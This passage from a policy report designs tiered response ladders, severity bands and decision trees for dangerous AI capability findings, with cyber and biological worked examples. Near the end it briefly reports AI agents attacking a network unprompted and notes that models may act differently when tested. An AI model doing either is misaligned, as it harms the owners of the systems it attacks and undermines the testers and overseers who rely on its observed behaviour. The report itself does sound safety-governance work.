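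- Reduce the five levels to three, with "guarded" as the normal state.
- Give the public specific steps to take with each alert, and aim alerts at the region or sector under threat.
- Write criteria for changing the level and appoint dedicated staff, which the system had lacked.
- Return to "guarded" within 15 days unless credible intelligence justifies a longer alert.

The task force made its last recommendation because officials found it easy to raise the level and hard to lower it. It said "the escalators need to run both ways". Its members split evenly on whether to keep the colours.

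Shapiro and Cohen judged the system a failure, but the task force credited it with prompting detailed planning by police forces, fire departments and companies. The task force included police chiefs and former department employees, who may have been inclined to view this planning favourably. Shapiro and Cohen agreed with the task force that people need to know what to do at each level. Clear instructions might not have made the public alerts effective, though, because the underlying intelligence was often vague.

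Grossman (2015) found that the replacement, the National Terrorism Advisory System, had issued no alerts since it began, and concluded that neither system had effectively protected or reassured the public.

### What a good set of tiers needs

A set of tiers should pass three tests:

1. Every capability finding fits one tier, and only one.
2. People do different things in adjacent tiers.
3. Each tier has an owner, a deadline and a condition for leaving it.

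Designers can apply the second test by describing two adjacent tiers to the person on duty and asking what they would do tomorrow under each. If the answers are the same, the designers should merge the tiers. The terrorism alerts failed this test for most businesses and members of the public. CISA's Track and Track* barely pass, because the only difference is closer monitoring under Track*.

The condition for leaving a tier needs particular care with AI, because a dangerous capability remains for as long as someone can run the model. If restrictions expired automatically, a developer could regain full access by waiting. A terrorism alert, by contrast, can reasonably expire after 15 days, because the plot may collapse or pass its date.

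But restrictions with no end date could outlast their purpose. A better rule is to set different defaults for defenders' emergency work and for restrictions on the model. The emergency work should end on a fixed date unless the coordinator renews the warning, because a hospital can't stay in crisis mode indefinitely. The restrictions should continue until testers show that the model's safeguards work or that defenders have closed the gap, with a review date on which the owner must explain any extension.

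### How many tiers?

Two tiers, watching and intervening, would be simplest and give people only one boundary to argue about. But this would leave the same gap as OpenAI's policy, with no middle tier to trigger slow preparations early. If securing a model's weights takes four months, the developer needs to start at least that long before it has a model that others would badly want to steal.

A new tier would mostly add another boundary to dispute, though there are reasonable arguments for adding one. A tier like Track* could catch small gains that add up over several models, but a developer can also catch them by retesting more often within Track. An emergency tier above Act could handle attacks in progress, but a developer can also set a shorter deadline within Act when an attack has begun. In both cases, the same people would do much the same work with or without the new tier.

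Three tiers therefore seems the best starting point. The 2009 task force also chose three, but this is weak support because the task force was designing public warnings about terrorism. A developer that manages many models might have good reason to add a fourth tier, provided its staff would respond differently at that tier.

### One ladder or several?

A single ladder shared by all parties is easy to communicate, since a maintainer who hears "Act" knows at once that the matter is urgent. But the parties have different powers and face different dangers. A DNA synthesis firm, for example, can do nothing useful about a new way to attack web browsers. SSVC already gives suppliers, deployers and coordinators separate outcomes for this reason.

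If each party had its own set of tiers, people would have to translate between them, since one party's "Scheduled" might be another's "Coordinate". The best compromise is to share the tier names but write different instructions for each party. The coordinator would also assign each party's tier separately. A developer could be in Act because its model is dangerous, while defenders are only in Attend because nobody hostile can use the model yet. To avoid confusion, every notice should list each party's tier.

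### An illustrative ladder

The ladder below lists the actions open to three parties in each of three tiers. A party also leaves its tier by moving up to the next one if new evidence crosses the next action threshold.

| Tier | Party and owner | What they do | Deadline | When they can step down or close the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track | Developer: head of testing | Record the finding and retest as the model or its tools improve | Record within 7 days; retest every 90 days | The developer retires the model or shows that the finding was wrong |
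| Track | Coordinator: duty analyst | Log any report and check whether other models have the same capability | 14 days | The developer closes the case and no other model is affected |
| Track | Defender: security or safety contact | Continue normal work and read the coordinator's summaries | Each quarter | The coordinator closes the case |
| Attend | Developer: head of security | Notify the coordinator, protect the weights, build filters and list vetted users; don't widen access meanwhile | Notify within 72 hours; finish within 120 days | Outside testers confirm that the safeguards work |
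| Attend | Coordinator: head of the cyber or biological team | Verify the finding and brief the defenders it affects | 14 days | Defenders confirm that their plans are ready |
| Attend | Defender: head of security or safety | Identify weak points, then write and rehearse an emergency plan | 30 days | The plan passes a rehearsal and any long-term fixes are in place |
| Act | Developer: chief executive, or duty manager if unavailable | Limit the model to vetted users or withdraw it; pause training if the weights are not secure | 24 hours | Independent testers and the coordinator agree that wider access is safe |
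| Act | Coordinator: director | Warn and convene defenders; if the developer refuses to act, contact an official with power to restrict the model | 24 hours | All affected defenders report that they have finished |
| Act | Defender: chief executive | Carry out the plan, for example by patching systems or holding suspicious DNA orders | 3 days | The fix is in place, or 15 days pass without a renewed warning |

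The deadlines are illustrative, but some have precedents. O'Brien and colleagues note that a 2022 US law requires critical infrastructure operators to report cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, and that federal agencies have had to report theirs within an hour. The three-day limit matches CISA's shortest patching deadline, and the 15-day limit comes from the terrorism task force.

The parties do most of their preparation in Attend, the middle tier. If the developer has built its list of vetted users during Attend, it can restrict the model within a day once Act begins. The parties also depend on each other. In Act, the developer can't widen access until the coordinator agrees, and the coordinator should first ask whether defenders have finished their repairs.

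O'Brien and colleagues describe a biological scenario that shows how the ladder could work. A developer has an AI tool that designs viruses, and with each version, a larger share of its designs look viable. Before the latest release, academic researchers find that the tool could help someone create a pathogen with chosen features, such as easier transmission. DNA synthesis firms generally screen orders by comparing them with known dangerous sequences, but the tool can design proteins that look different and do the same harm. Forecasts suggest that many more groups could build a similar tool within 6 to 12 months.

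The developer would be in Act, so it would have 24 hours to restrict the tool to vetted users, perhaps researchers at recognised institutions. The coordinator would also be in Act and would arrange for a government laboratory to check the finding. DNA synthesis firms would be in Attend, because no attacker has the tool yet. They would have 30 days to write an emergency plan and would begin developing screening that doesn't rely only on similarity to known sequences. Software maintainers would not be notified, since they can't help.

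If someone stole the tool's weights, the synthesis firms would move to Act and start holding suspicious orders for expert review. Even without a theft, they would need the new screening within about six months, before other groups might have similar tools, so the coordinator should add that date to their Attend deadline.

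## Putting numbers on severity and on the point of action

The ladder specifies what people do in each tier, but not how dangerous a finding must be to trigger that tier. To set those thresholds, designers need numerical estimates of how much harm a capability could do and how likely that harm is, because words such as "severe" and "unacceptable" don't quantify either.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) looks at the risk limits regulators use in aviation, nuclear power, shipping and other fields, and finds that limits stated only in words appear to be very uncommon. AI developers and lawmakers have also started to use numbers, at least for the size of the harm, but their numbers differ widely.

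### What counts as severe

OpenAI sets the highest bar. Under its 2025 framework, harm is severe if thousands of people are killed or gravely injured, or if economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The company chose this bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it has other safeguards for lesser harms. An earlier version, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, had the same damage figure but described the human harm only as affecting "many individuals", which could mean 20 people or 20,000.

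The state laws start much lower. The New York State Senate's bill amending the RAISE Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The threshold was previously 100 people, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). California's SB 53 has the same definition as the amended New York law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) also uses 50 people and $1 billion, as does the final law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

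O'Brien and colleagues would involve the President at a threshold in between, when there are pressing threats to hundreds or thousands of lives. They gave no equivalent figure for damage.

All these figures fit on one logarithmic scale, on which each severity band covers ten times as much harm as the one before.

| Deaths | Damage | Who draws a line here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | $100 million to $1 billion | CISA's top value for harm to the public begins at "multiple fatalities" |
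| 10 to 99 | $1 billion to $10 billion | California, New York and Illinois: more than 50 people or $1 billion |
| 100 to 999 | $10 billion to $100 billion | O'Brien and colleagues: involve the President |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | $100 billion to $1 trillion | OpenAI: severe harm |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | $1 trillion to $10 trillion | Nobody listed here |
| 100,000 to 999,999 | $10 trillion to $100 trillion | Nobody listed here |
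| 1 million or more | $100 trillion or more | Nobody listed here |

With the columns paired this way, both halves of the state definition fall in one row, and so do both halves of OpenAI's. If a finding's deaths and damage fall in different rows, analysts should use the more severe row.

CISA's top value spans nearly the whole table, from a few deaths to a million or more. That range may be good enough for software flaws, most of which will never kill anyone. But almost any AI capability worth reporting to a government could kill several people, so nearly every finding would get the top value and the question would no longer help set priorities.

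The differences between the other definitions also matter. If a model were found to be capable of disabling hospital systems and killing 200 people while acting without human supervision, the finding would count as a catastrophic risk in all three states. O'Brien and colleagues would take it to the President if the threat was pressing, but it would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

The definitions also differ slightly in what they count. The states and OpenAI count serious injuries along with deaths, while O'Brien and colleagues count only deaths. OpenAI counts economic damage of any kind, but the states count only damage to or loss of property, and New York excludes falls in the value of shares. The states also require a single incident, so a series of attacks that each killed 20 people might never qualify.

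New York and Illinois further limit the definition to three kinds of model behaviour:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

A cyberattack that a human hacker directs with a model's help therefore appears not to count, however many people it kills. A shared severity scale should measure only the harm, and designers can ask separately how that harm would come about.

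### What a band can and cannot settle

Severity bands limit disagreement but don't end it. If two analysts' estimates differ by a factor of three and are equally likely to fall anywhere on the logarithmic scale, the analysts will choose different bands about half the time, but they will never be more than one band apart. Narrower bands would look more precise but produce more disputes.

A standard must also specify whether a band describes the size of the harm if it happens or the expected harm (size multiplied by probability). In an example from O'Brien and colleagues, a reader takes "high" to mean 10 expected deaths. That could mean 10 near-certain deaths or a one-in-a-million chance of 10 million deaths. Officials would prepare for these differently, so it is better to record the size of the harm in the band and estimate its probability separately.

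None of the definitions above includes a probability. The state laws refer to a "foreseeable and material risk", which might mean one chance in ten or one in 10,000. To decide when to act, people also need to know how likely the harm is and the downsides of acting.

### When an action pays for itself

The calculation needs four quantities:

- C is the cost of the action.
- H is the size of the harm if it happens, in the same units as C.
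- p is the probability of the harm during the period that the action covers.
- e is the share of the expected harm that the action removes.

Without the action, the expected harm is p × H. The action removes e × p × H of it, so it pays for itself if that amount is greater than C. Dividing both sides by e × H gives the lowest probability at which the action is worthwhile:

p > C / (e × H)

Take a capability that could cause $100 billion of harm, the bottom of OpenAI's range. The figures for the two actions below are invented.

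1. Delaying the model's release costs $500 million and halves the expected harm. The break-even probability is $500 million / (0.5 × $100 billion), or 1%.
2. Privately warning the defenders most at risk costs $1 million and removes 1% of the expected harm. The break-even probability is $1 million / (0.01 × $100 billion), or 0.1%.

If the probability is 0.5%, the warning is worth $5 million and costs $1 million, so the coordinator should send it. The delay would avoid $250 million of expected harm but cost $500 million, so the developer should not delay yet. At 2%, both actions are worthwhile, and the delay does far more good because it avoids $1 billion of expected harm.

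Cheap actions therefore belong in lower tiers. If these were the only two actions available, a finding about a possible $100 billion harm would fall in Track if the probability of harm were below 0.1%, in Attend between 0.1% and 1%, and in Act above 1%. The parties would keep sending warnings in Act, since the warning is still worth its cost there.

An action's tier should depend on its cost relative to how much of the harm it removes, not on cost alone. If the defenders ignored most warnings, so that the same $1 million removed only 0.01% of the expected harm, the break-even probability would rise to 10%. The warning would then belong in a higher tier than the delay, or in no tier at all.

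The size of the harm changes the answer as much as its probability does.

| Harm if it happens | Delay pays above | Warning pays above |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Never, since it only breaks even at 100% | 10% |
| $10 billion | 10% | 1% |
| $100 billion | 1% | 0.1% |
| $1 trillion | 0.1% | 0.01% |

Each step up the severity scale reduces the break-even probability tenfold, so an analyst who confuses ten deaths with a million would get the point of action wrong by a factor of 100,000. The upper bands are therefore worth having, even though nobody has yet set a threshold there.

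### Comparing a strong action with a gentler one

A developer often has to choose between two actions rather than between acting and doing nothing. Suppose filters would cost $50 million and remove 40% of a $100 billion expected harm, while withdrawing the model would cost $2 billion and remove 90%. Compared with doing nothing, withdrawal is worth its cost at probabilities above about 2.2%. Compared with filters, it costs an extra $1.95 billion and removes an extra 50 percentage points of the harm, so it is the better choice only above 3.9%. A withdrawal threshold of 2.2% would therefore lead developers to withdraw models at probabilities between 2.2% and 3.9%, where filters are the better choice.

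C is usually the easiest of the four quantities to estimate. OpenAI, for instance, can work out the dollar cost of the computing power for its new monitoring. Estimating e is much harder, because a delay removes harm only if somebody uses the time, for example to patch software. If nobody does, e could be close to zero and hardly any probability would justify the cost. Defenders can make better use of a delay if they have rehearsed their plans, which is another reason to rehearse them in Attend.

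The break-even probability also depends on who calculates it, because the developer pays for a delay while the public would suffer most of the harm. If the developer expected to bear only a tenth of a $100 billion loss, through lawsuits and lost customers, its break-even probability would be 10% instead of 1%. A company that follows its financial interests could therefore wait until the probability of harm was ten times the level at which society would want it to act. Koessler and colleagues conclude for similar reasons that regulators should ideally set the acceptable level of risk, because they have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies.

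### The case for risk thresholds

The break-even rule gives a different answer for each action. A risk threshold instead sets a single limit that the developer must stay below. Other industries have used such limits for decades. Koessler and colleagues cite US guidance that aircraft failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For British nuclear plants, a risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

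In many industries, companies must make a risk that falls between two limits of this kind "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. This is stricter than the break-even rule. If "grossly" meant ten times as much, a developer would have to accept the $500 million delay above 0.1% rather than above 1%. Critics object that the principle is vague and can stifle innovation. An AI standard could avoid at least the vagueness by stating the multiple.

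Koessler and colleagues make several arguments for risk thresholds in AI. A limit in deaths or dollars applies equally to biological and cyber risks, so a company won't spend heavily on reducing one while neglecting a greater danger from the other. Capability thresholds set separately for each field might allow much more risk in one field than another without anyone noticing. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company with an impressive new model to decide that whatever risk it poses must be acceptable. And because a limit on risk does not prescribe particular safeguards, companies can look for cheaper or better ones.

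These are good arguments, especially the one about deciding in advance. But Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to choose capability thresholds, and then basing most decisions on the capability thresholds. They think risk estimates are still too unreliable to be the sole basis for deciding whether to release a model, and that tests of a model's abilities are considerably less uncertain.

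An example with invented numbers shows how this could work:

1. A regulator decides that a model may add no more than 1 in 1,000 to the yearly probability of an attack that kills over 100 people.
2. Analysts estimate that ten groups a year seriously attempt such an attack, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without the model. The existing risk is about 1 in 10,000 a year.
3. The model would reach the limit if it raised the total to 11 in 10,000, which means making each group about 11 times more likely to succeed.
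4. Experts judge which abilities would help that much, such as guiding a novice through the two hardest steps.
5. The developer tests for those abilities. If the model has them, the developer must add safeguards that are good enough to bring the estimated risk back below the limit.

When the developer's staff test a model, they only have to find out whether it can guide a novice through the two steps. Analysts can revise the other figures, such as the number of hostile groups, once or twice a year, with help from intelligence agencies that know more about these groups than the developer does.

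Koessler and colleagues also see a limited direct role for risk thresholds. A company that exceeded one could be obliged to notify its board or regulator, or to commission further outside tests. These responses would fit well in Attend, since a doubtful estimate is reason enough to notify someone or run more tests, even when it is a poor reason to withdraw a model.

They would still let a company keep a capability threshold that seems to allow too much risk, if the benefits are large or the company has good reason to doubt the risk estimate. Some flexibility is sensible while estimates are this poor, but it could bring back the motivated reasoning that the limit was meant to prevent. The company should at least have to explain the exception to someone outside the company.

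### Are the probabilities just guesses?

Koessler and colleagues accept that there is little data from AI incidents and that researchers don't understand well why AI systems fail. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about potential attackers, so neither has all the relevant information.

Estimates this rough can't support fine distinctions, but tiers don't need them. In the $100 billion example, probabilities of 0.2% and 0.8% both lead to a warning and no delay. A range from 0.05% to 5% would be a problem because it spans all three tiers. The analysts would need rules for acting under uncertainty, but they would at least know what they needed to find out.

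A company that avoids numbers still has to guess how likely harm is. If it releases a model after a worrying test, it has in effect judged that the probability of harm is low enough. Unless it writes that judgement down, nobody can check it later.

A company may also deliberately underestimate a risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the risk into stages and asking different people to estimate each one. For a biological attack, the stages could be forming the idea, acquiring the materials, producing larger quantities, preparing them for use and releasing them. Splitting up the estimates makes it harder for one person to produce a convenient result, but errors multiply. If all five assessors give half the true probability for their stage, the combined figure will be 1/32 of the true one. Regulators would need to check some of the estimates themselves.

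### Do the worst cases swamp everything else?

A 1% chance of 100 deaths is one expected death. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths is 100 expected deaths, so the less likely event dominates the total even though people usually know far less about it. Someone willing to imagine a large enough disaster can justify almost anything. For a harm of $100 trillion, the $500 million delay would be worth its cost if the probability were above 1 in 100,000, but nobody can estimate such a probability for a new AI capability with any confidence.

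Estimates should still cover the worst cases, since preventing them is a large part of the reason for having tiers. A good approach is to make a separate estimate for each severity band and require a specific account of how the harm would happen. The claim that "the model might end civilisation" would not be enough to put a finding in the top band, but an account of how a group could use the model to make a transmissible virus might be, if biologists found each step plausible.

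Some regulators go further and give large accidents extra weight. According to Koessler and colleagues, the Dutch nuclear industry's limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills 10 people and 1 in 10 million a year for one that kills 100. An accident that kills ten times as many people must therefore be 100 times less likely, whereas the break-even rule would require it to be only ten times less likely.

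AI regulators also have no standard limit to copy. In one survey of industries and countries, cited by Koessler and colleagues, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Anyone setting a limit also has to decide how many dangers it covers. A limit of 1 in 1,000 for each of ten separate dangers allows a total risk of nearly 1 in 100. US rules for rocket launches used to set separate limits for debris, toxic release and blast, but now set a single combined limit about equal to their total.

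### Does the rule put a price on lives?

When C is in dollars and H includes deaths, someone has to convert one into the other. Many people find this offensive, and it can hide unfairness, such as when the people who benefit from a model aren't the ones it endangers.

The existing definitions already measure harm in both lives and money. If New York's lawmakers considered 50 casualties and $1 billion of damage equally serious, they valued each casualty at $20 million. The earlier figure of 100 people implied $10 million. The lawmakers probably just chose round numbers, but a developer that uses the definition will still treat 50 casualties and $1 billion of damage as equivalent.

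Designers can avoid putting a fixed price on a life by counting deaths without converting them to dollars. If a capability has a 1% chance of killing 10,000 people and a $500 million delay halves the expected deaths, the delay saves 50 lives on average, at $10 million each. Officials must still decide whether this is worthwhile, but the public can see what they decided. Designers can also add protections that don't depend on the total harm. US oil and gas facilities, for instance, must meet stricter limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

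### What about the benefits, and the risks that already exist?

Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators should consider a model's benefits when they set a limit on its risk, and allow more risk for a more valuable technology. Benefits are hard to measure, though. Maritime regulators worked out how much benefit should outweigh one expected death by looking at aviation, and used company revenues to measure the benefit. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, because a scientific discovery can be worth far more to the public than to the company whose model helped to make it.

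In the break-even rule, C should include lost benefits. If the $500 million delay also cost hospitals and other users $1 billion, the total cost would be $1.5 billion and the break-even probability would rise from 1% to 3%. A developer that counts only its own lost revenue or a regulator that counts only the danger will get the break-even probability wrong.

Because criminals attacked hospitals before they had AI, p should measure only what the model adds. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating this increase in absolute terms. A model that doubles a one-in-a-million risk adds far less danger than one that raises a 10% risk to 11%, even though the relative increase is much larger.

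They were less sure what to count as existing risk. If a developer includes models that its competitors have released or will soon release, its own model may seem to add almost no risk. Every developer can make the same argument, and each could behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

The break-even rule has this problem too. Suppose three developers are about to release models with the same dangerous capability, and an attacker needs only one of them. Together the models create a 4% chance of a $100 billion harm. If one developer delays, at a cost of $500 million, the delay achieves nothing because the attacker uses another model. If all three delay and the risk halves, they avoid $2 billion of expected harm for $1.5 billion. Each developer could therefore calculate correctly and still decide to release, even though a joint delay would be worthwhile. For capabilities that several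 developers share, the coordinator should do the calculation for all of them together.

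## Choosing the questions that decide the tier

An analyst can rarely work out a break-even probability as soon as a report arrives. SSVC replaces that calculation with a few questions. The five questions in CISA's tree give poor results when reused for AI capabilities.

### An unreleased model in CISA's tree

Suppose a developer's testers find that an unreleased model can break into the control systems of power grids without human help. Under CISA's definitions, an analyst would answer as follows:

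1. Exploitation is "none", because nobody has attacked anyone this way and no public demonstration exists.
2. The attack is automatable.
3. Technical impact is total.
4. Power is an essential function and a long blackout would probably kill several people, so the combined consequences are high.

The result is Attend. It would stay Attend even if someone published a working demonstration, which would change exploitation to "public proof of concept". Only a real attack could raise it to Act, so no finding made before misuse can reach the top tier. That is tolerable for software flaws, because CISA has to choose among thousands of them, many of which attackers will never use, but it is a bad rule for a capability that could black out a region the first time someone uses it.

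These questions work even less well for a biological finding. If a model could guide a small team through making a lethal virus, the attack would still involve laboratory work, so the analyst would have to answer "no" on automation. Technical impact measures control over a piece of software, which this attack doesn't involve. Choosing "partial" would lead to Track and choosing "total" would lead to Track*, and for both CISA advises fixing the problem within standard update timelines.

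### Why capabilities don't behave like flaws

CISA's outcomes mostly specify how soon to install a fix, but an AI capability can't be patched. A developer that trained its model to be worse at finding vulnerabilities would probably also make it worse at repairing them. The realistic responses are to restrict the model and strengthen its likely targets.

CISA's tree ignores whether a patch exists, but a tree for AI capabilities should count a model's safeguards, because they are already working or failing when the analyst looks at them.

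A model's capabilities also depend on the system built around it. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes agents as models combined with planning, memory, outside tools and the ability to carry out complex tasks on their own. Zakaria (2026) warns in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that connecting a biological design tool to such a system could lower the barriers to misuse. A finding should therefore describe the whole set-up the testers used, and analysts should answer the questions again when the developer adds a major tool.

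Withdrawing a model mostly delays the problem, unlike patching a software flaw, which ends the problem once customers install the patch. Other developers will usually reach the same capability. O'Brien and colleagues point out that models behind the frontier may someday do what only the most advanced models can do today.

Because nobody can recall released weights, analysts should run a finding through the decision tree before release, based on the access the developer plans to give.

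### Seven candidate questions

These seven questions cover the mismatches. The answers are illustrative.

| Question | Possible answers | Use in a short tree |
|---|---|---|
| How much harm could one successful use do? | Under 10 deaths; 10 to 999; 1,000 or more | Keep |
| How much uplift does the model give? | Little; moderate; large | Merge with the next question |
| Who could use it? | Well-funded teams; trained individuals; novices | Merge with uplift |
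| Who has access now? | Internal; limited; public; open-weight | Merge with safeguards |
| How strong are the safeguards? | Confirmed by outside testers; weak or unconfirmed | Merge with access |
| When will others have it? | Already; within a year; later | Drop, and use it to set deadlines |
| Has anyone misused it? | No; yes | Drop, and count misuse as proof of exposure |

A tree with all seven would have 1,296 rows, 36 times as many as CISA's. That is too many outcomes to check for mistakes, let alone negotiate with other companies and governments. CERT/CC wants every decision point to be explainable to non-experts, which is harder with a long tree.

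Each extra question also gives analysts another chance to disagree. If two analysts gave the same answer to each question 90% of the time, and their disagreements were independent across questions, they would agree on all seven only 48% of the time. With four questions, they would agree on all of them 66% of the time.

Uplift and "who could use it" overlap, because a model that helps novices is dangerous for the same reason that it gives large uplift. Asking who gains can cover both. RAND, a research organisation, appears to have made a similar choice. According to a summary in ThinkTankWeekly's *Developing a Risk Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence Enabled Biological Design* (2026), RAND's tool rates the severity of a biological modification and the technical skill it requires, including how far AI helps less skilled people.

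Access and safeguards together determine whether a hostile person can use the capability, so they form one question about exposure. In SSVC, CERT/CC similarly uses a single rating of how useful an exploit is to cover both whether the attack can be automated and the value of what the attacker would reach.

How soon others will have the capability matters a great deal, but mostly to defenders. It affects how fast they must work rather than what they must do. If analysts expect rival models to have the capability in eight months, perhaps because open-weight models have usually trailed the best closed ones by about that long, defenders should finish their long-term fixes before then.

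The analyst doesn't need a separate question about misuse, although CISA's tree depends on that question most. Misuse shows that a hostile person has reached the capability and that the safeguards didn't stop them, so the analyst can set exposure to high. A high exposure rating raises the tier in the most serious cases, and the analyst doesn't have to wait for an attack to give one.

### An illustrative tree

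This tree is an illustration, not a published standard, and nobody has tested it. It has three questions.

One question is who gains from the model, and the possible answers are nobody much, skilled groups and novices. A group gains if its members complete the hardest steps of the task much more often with the model than with older tools. A real standard would have to specify how much more often. Rival models with the same new ability don't count as older tools, because otherwise every developer could claim that its own model adds nothing.

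The question "How much harm could one successful use do?" has three possible answers, which group the severity bands into fewer than 10 deaths or less than $1 billion in damage, 10 to 999 deaths or $1 billion to $100 billion in damage, and anything above that. The top group starts at the same level as OpenAI's definition of severe harm. It covers a huge range, so analysts should still record the exact band.

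How exposed is the capability? Analysts look this up from two facts:

| Current access | Outside testers have confirmed the safeguards | Safeguards are weak or unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Low | Medium |
| Limited | Low | Medium |
| Public | Low | High |
| Open-weight or stolen | High | High |

The safeguards must suit the level of access. An internal model mainly needs its weights protected, while a public model also needs filters and monitoring. "Limited" access should mean that the developer has checked who the users are and why they want the model. NTI's *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* describes a similar framework for biological AI tools that combines risk levels, tiers of access and ways to verify that users are legitimate.

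The full table has 27 combinations, nine of which share the top line.

| Who gains | Possible harm | Low exposure: developer | Medium exposure: developer | Low or medium exposure: defenders | High exposure: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody much | Any | Track | Track | Track | Track |
| Skilled groups | Under 10 deaths | Track | Track | Track | Track |
| Skilled groups | 10 to 999 deaths | Track | Attend | Attend | Attend |
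| Skilled groups | 1,000 or more | Track | Attend | Attend | Act |
| Novices | Under 10 deaths | Track | Track | Track | Attend |
| Novices | 10 to 999 deaths | Track | Attend | Attend | Act |
| Novices | 1,000 or more | Track | Act | Attend | Act |

The coordinator uses the higher of the developer's tier and the defenders' tier. Defenders judge exposure by the most exposed model known to have the capability, which may belong to another company.

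If the model gives nobody much added capability, everyone stays in Track even when the possible harm is enormous, because restricting the model would remove almost none of the risk. Defenders can be in a higher tier than a developer with good safeguards because they need to prepare for the next developer's model, but they don't reach Act until exposure is high.

The table gives each party's starting tier. A new answer can raise that tier, but a party can move down only by meeting the conditions in the ladder. Otherwise a developer could leave the Act tier by persuading one analyst to change an answer.

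### A cyber finding

This example adds invented details to the case of the model that can break into power grids. Engineers with no security training used it to take over 6 of 10 test networks, while a similar group with older tools took over none. Analysts estimate that a successful attack could cause $150 billion in damage. Only employees can use the model, but no outsider has tested how well the company protects its weights.

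The model helps novices, the harm is in the top group, and exposure is medium. The developer starts in Act, one tier higher than CISA's tree would put it. It has 24 hours to limit the model to vetted staff, and must pause training if it can't show that the weights are secure. The coordinator is also in Act. Grid operators are in Attend, so they have 30 days to write and rehearse an emergency plan.

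Two months later, outside testers confirm that the weights are well protected. The developer can resume training, but it remains in Act until the testers and the coordinator agree that wider access is safe. If it released the model publicly with untested filters, exposure would become high and the grid operators would also move to Act.

### A biological finding

In an invented example, a small company makes a tool that suggests changes to viruses for use in gene therapy. In a trial with a harmless virus, trained virologists reach a difficult design goal in 40% of attempts with the tool and 10% without it. Students fail with or without it. Biologists judge that a skilled group could use the tool to make a virus that would kill several thousand people. Forty vetted laboratories have access to the tool, and nobody outside the company has tested its safeguards.

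Skilled groups gain, the harm is in the top group, and exposure is medium, so both the developer and the defenders are in the Attend tier. The company must notify the coordinator within 72 hours and finish its safeguards within 120 days.

Suppose the company had planned to publish the weights next month. If analysts rerun the tree with access set to "open-weight", the result is Act for everyone, and no safeguard added later could reduce exposure. The company should cancel the release, and under the ladder it can't widen access while it is in Attend anyway.

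The tier could also rise without any change to the tool. If another company's AI agent could operate the tool well enough for students to match the virologists, the tool would then be helping novices, and its developer would move to the Act tier. The developer is a small company and might not notice this, so the coordinator should ask for a new test whenever much better agents appear.

### How much would disagreement matter?

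Analysts in the SSVC pilot agreed least about harm, which this tree relies on heavily. Numerical bands may help, but no one has tested whether they do. Even so, a one-step disagreement between two analysts on harm would change the developer's tier in only six of the 18 places where it could occur, and never by more than one tier.

The question of who gains from the model is riskier to get wrong. An analyst who concludes that almost nobody gains, when skilled groups do, can put a finding in Track that belongs in Act. Testers should therefore spend more effort comparing people with and without the model than refining the estimated death toll.

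Language models might help answer some of the questions. *Prompting the Priorities* (2025) tested language models on SSVC questions about software flaws, and Gemini scored an F1 of 0.79 on exploitation. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect. The paper concludes that language models can automate SSVC decisions effectively. But human analysts also did best on exploitation, which often has public evidence, and a good score there is only weak evidence of how well a language model would judge uplift.

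Analysts also need the right information from developers. The report form that O'Brien and colleagues suggested includes test results, safeguards and computing power, but not the possible harm or who has access. A form for this tree would need to include those as well.

### What if the model acts harmfully unprompted?

All three questions assume that a person misuses the model. But a model might also attack a network without being asked, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026. O'Brien and colleagues thought a tendency to cause extreme harm was worth reporting, even though it isn't a capability.

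There is a good case for asking separately whether a model follows its instructions. If two models are equally skilled at hacking, the one that ignores its instructions is more dangerous. Vetting users does little to contain it, since the threat comes from the model itself.

But a separate yes-or-no question would double the tree to 54 rows, and in most of them the answer would make no difference. A strong tendency to do harm matters little in a model that can't do much. The tendency is also hard to measure, because a model may behave differently when it can tell it's being tested.

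A simpler rule is to treat a model that has tried to do serious harm unprompted as a novice who already has access. The analyst answers "novices" to the first question and sets exposure to at least medium, or to high if the model can reach outside systems and monitoring doesn't reliably stop it. An internal model that could kill thousands would then start in the Act tier.

The coordinator's notice should still state that the danger comes from the model itself, because the developer must then pause the model's runs or remove its tools. Shortening the list of approved users won't help much. If such cases become common, they will probably need their own tree.

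### Published trees for AI systems

CERT/CC has drafted an SSVC-style tree for flaws in AI agents. CERT/CC's *AIVSS* is unfinished, and its introduction is still a placeholder. It has three questions with three answers each:

- Exploitation: the same answers as in CISA's tree.
- Agentic impact level: a "copilot" needs human oversight and can't run code, a "specialist" has significant autonomy within one field, and a "prime mover" has broad autonomy and can direct other systems or change its own logic.
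- Systemic impact: contained, significant or critical, where "critical" includes threats to public safety or critical infrastructure.

Of the 27 combinations, one leads to Defer, seven to Scheduled, 11 to Out-of-cycle and eight to Immediate. Two of the Immediate cases don't involve active exploitation. A flaw in a prime mover that could threaten critical infrastructure is Immediate even if nobody has published a way to exploit it. CERT/CC has therefore already dropped the requirement of active exploitation for the top tier, which is the feature of CISA's tree that fits AI worst.

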